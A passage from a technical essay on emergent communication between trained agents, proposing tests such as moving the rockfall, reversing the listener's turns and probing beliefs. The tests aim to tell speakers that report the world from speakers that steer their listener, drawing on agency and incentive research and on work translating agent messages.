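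A better test would keep the original listener and move the rockfall after the speaker has sent its message. Suppose the treasure is in the north and the rockfall moves from top right to top left. A listener that heard N turns right and succeeds, while one that heard L turns left and fails. Over all six situations, the reports would still succeed every time and the commands two-thirds of the time. A listener that treats several messages as synonyms for "go left" would fail in the same way. Each agent also receives only the kinds of input it saw in training, so unfamiliar inputs are less likely to cause a failure. However, a command that names a destination, such as "go to the north cell", would still pass the test.

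### Reversing the listener's turns

Another way to test whether the speaker is trying to produce a particular action is to change how the listener responds to messages, keep the new response fixed, and let the speaker continue learning. If the speaker is trying to steer the listener, it should change which messages it sends to get the old actions back.

This idea fits a definition of agency from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022). *Discovering Agents* proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Adaptation can therefore distinguish influence that a system aims at from incidental influence. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice that wants cheese will start going the other way if it knows that the cheese usually moves to the other side.

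By this definition, most trained policies aren't agents, because a speaker that has stopped learning will send the same messages however the listener responds. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the training process as the agent. The test likewise applies to what training rewards, not to what a trained speaker is trying to do.

A speaker that reports may also adapt. Suppose a listener in the ring has learned to use W, N and E correctly, and the experimenter then reverses all its turns. If the speaker keeps reporting accurately, the pair will fail every time. If the speaker swaps W and E, success rises to 67 percent. If it also replaces N with either of them, success rises to 83 percent, still without taking the rockfall into account. The speaker can bring success to 100 percent by sending E whenever the listener should turn left and W whenever it should turn right. Training on reward favors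 this last solution, so the test may turn a speaker that reports into one that steers.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, explain why in more general terms. They represent a decision as a graph with arrows showing what affects what. In the ring, the speaker's message affects the listener's belief (or whatever its network has in place of one), which affects its turn, which affects the reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ makes a difference to its expected reward. In the notation used here, this means that for some message $m$ and every optimal policy,

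$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_m}\mid o_S]\neq\mathbb{E}[U\mid o_S]$$

where $U$ is the reward and $U_{X_m}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had after $m$, with everything else as before. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The listener's belief and its turn are both on that path. A cooperative reporter can therefore have an incentive to control the listener's turn, just as a commander can.

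Their response incentive is more useful for separating the two codes. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. With the listener's policy fixed, the rockfall has a response incentive if the listener obeys L and R, because every optimal speaker must take account of it. If the listener understands W, N and E, the rockfall has no response incentive, because a speaker can ignore it and still succeed every time. Moving the rockfall was meant to reveal this difference, but here it is derived from the listener's policy and the rules of the game. The response incentive doesn't show which of several optimal codes a particular speaker has learned.

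Researchers could also build a speaker that doesn't adapt to its listener. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and may try to change its users' opinions to get more clicks. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences, so that changing opinions brings no reward. Researchers could similarly reward a speaker when a fixed decoder recovers the treasure's location from its message. Reversing the listener's turns would then give the speaker no reason to change its code. Such a speaker would be a useful control, although most speakers in this research learn from task reward.

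Kenton and colleagues also describe how to test whether an agent values a variable for its own sake, by removing the variable's later effects and checking whether the agent still adapts to changes in it. For example, the experimenter could choose the listener's turns at random while changing how the listener interprets symbols. A speaker rewarded for giving the listener accurate beliefs would still adapt, but one rewarded for finding treasure would have no reason to. With ordinary task reward, neither reporters nor commanders would have a reason to adapt.

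*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) addresses the more precise question of whether a specific outcome, and not just a variable, is the reason for an agent's policy. This could help identify speakers that aim for a particular turn whatever the facts. It is less helpful in a cooperative game, where a reporter and a commander can have the same reason for their policies, namely that the listener will turn the right way.

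An existing training method comes close to this test. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), a speaker learned with 50 listeners in succession, each starting from random weights and training for 6,000 iterations, to encourage languages that new listeners could learn easily. But because the listeners were also learning, they could adapt to the speaker's code and leave the speaker little incentive to change it, so the test would need listeners that don't adapt.

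### Beliefs and behavior

The last test compares what messages lead a listener to believe with what they lead it to do. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used this distinction to translate the vectors that trained agents send each other into English. A message's meaning can be defined semantically, as the belief it produces about the speaker's situation, $p(o_S\mid m,o_L)$, or pragmatically, as the behavior it produces in the listener, $\pi_L(a_L\mid o_L,m)$.

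The semantic and pragmatic translations of a message can be opposites. In one example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. The best semantic translation of "hexagon" is "many", because it gives the listener the more accurate belief. The pragmatic translation is "few", which is false, because only that word guarantees that the listener will pull the correct lever, "large".

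Andreas, Dragan and Klein chose the semantic approach because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They scored a translation by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs that the original and the translation produce. They also proved that translation lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ if the divergence is at most $D$ nats, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener chooses the best action given its beliefs. A divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, lowers the expected reward by at most 0.2. A small loss of reward doesn't imply a small difference in beliefs, since two messages can produce the same action and very different beliefs.

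They tested the method in several games, including one in which two cars that can't see each other must cross an intersection. To measure beliefs, they asked which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would be right half the time. To measure behavior, they paired a trained agent with recorded human play:

| Translation chosen by | Situation identified, human to agent | Situation identified, agent to simulated human | Reward | Games completed |
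|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 1.35 | 64% |
| How often messages occur in the same situations | 45% | 45% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Matching beliefs | 61% | 57% | 1.54 | 67% |

Two trained agents sharing a code identified the situation 85 percent of the time and earned a reward of 1.93. Translating by matching beliefs rather than by co-occurrence helped people and agents understand each other somewhat better, but made no difference to how many games they completed. Andreas and colleagues didn't build a translator that matched behavior, so the results don't show whether beliefs or actions are the better basis for translation.

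In the ring, the comparison works well for reports. With the rockfall at top right, W and N both make the listener turn left, but they produce different beliefs about the treasure. But commands also produce beliefs. Someone who knows the steering speaker's policy and hears L when the rockfall is at top right can infer that the treasure is in the west or the north. A translator that matches beliefs would treat "go left" and "the treasure is in the west or the north" as equivalent if people used them in the same situations.

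These beliefs are also an outside calculation, based on when the speaker sends each message. The listener's network may contain nothing like them. To check, researchers could train a probe to predict the speaker's observation from the listener's internal activity $h$, and measure what it adds to the action and the context:

$$I(h;o_S\mid a_L,o_L)$$

Lowe and colleagues trained their probes to predict the other agent's action instead. In the ring, someone who knows the rockfall and the listener's turn can correctly say where the treasure is two-thirds of the time. If the listener's network also encodes the treasure's place, the probe could be right every time, and the measure would be 0.67 bits. For a listener that receives only L or R, the measure would be zero.

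A probe on an early layer may score high just by reading the symbol, since the message is one of the network's inputs. Even a network with random weights would probably pass the symbol along, so an untrained listener is a useful comparison. A low score can also mislead, because a listener that treated the message as a report may keep only the turn by the final layer. Moving the rockfall after the message has arrived avoids both problems. A listener that kept only the turn would then sometimes go the wrong way, and one that carried the symbol along without using it would do no better.
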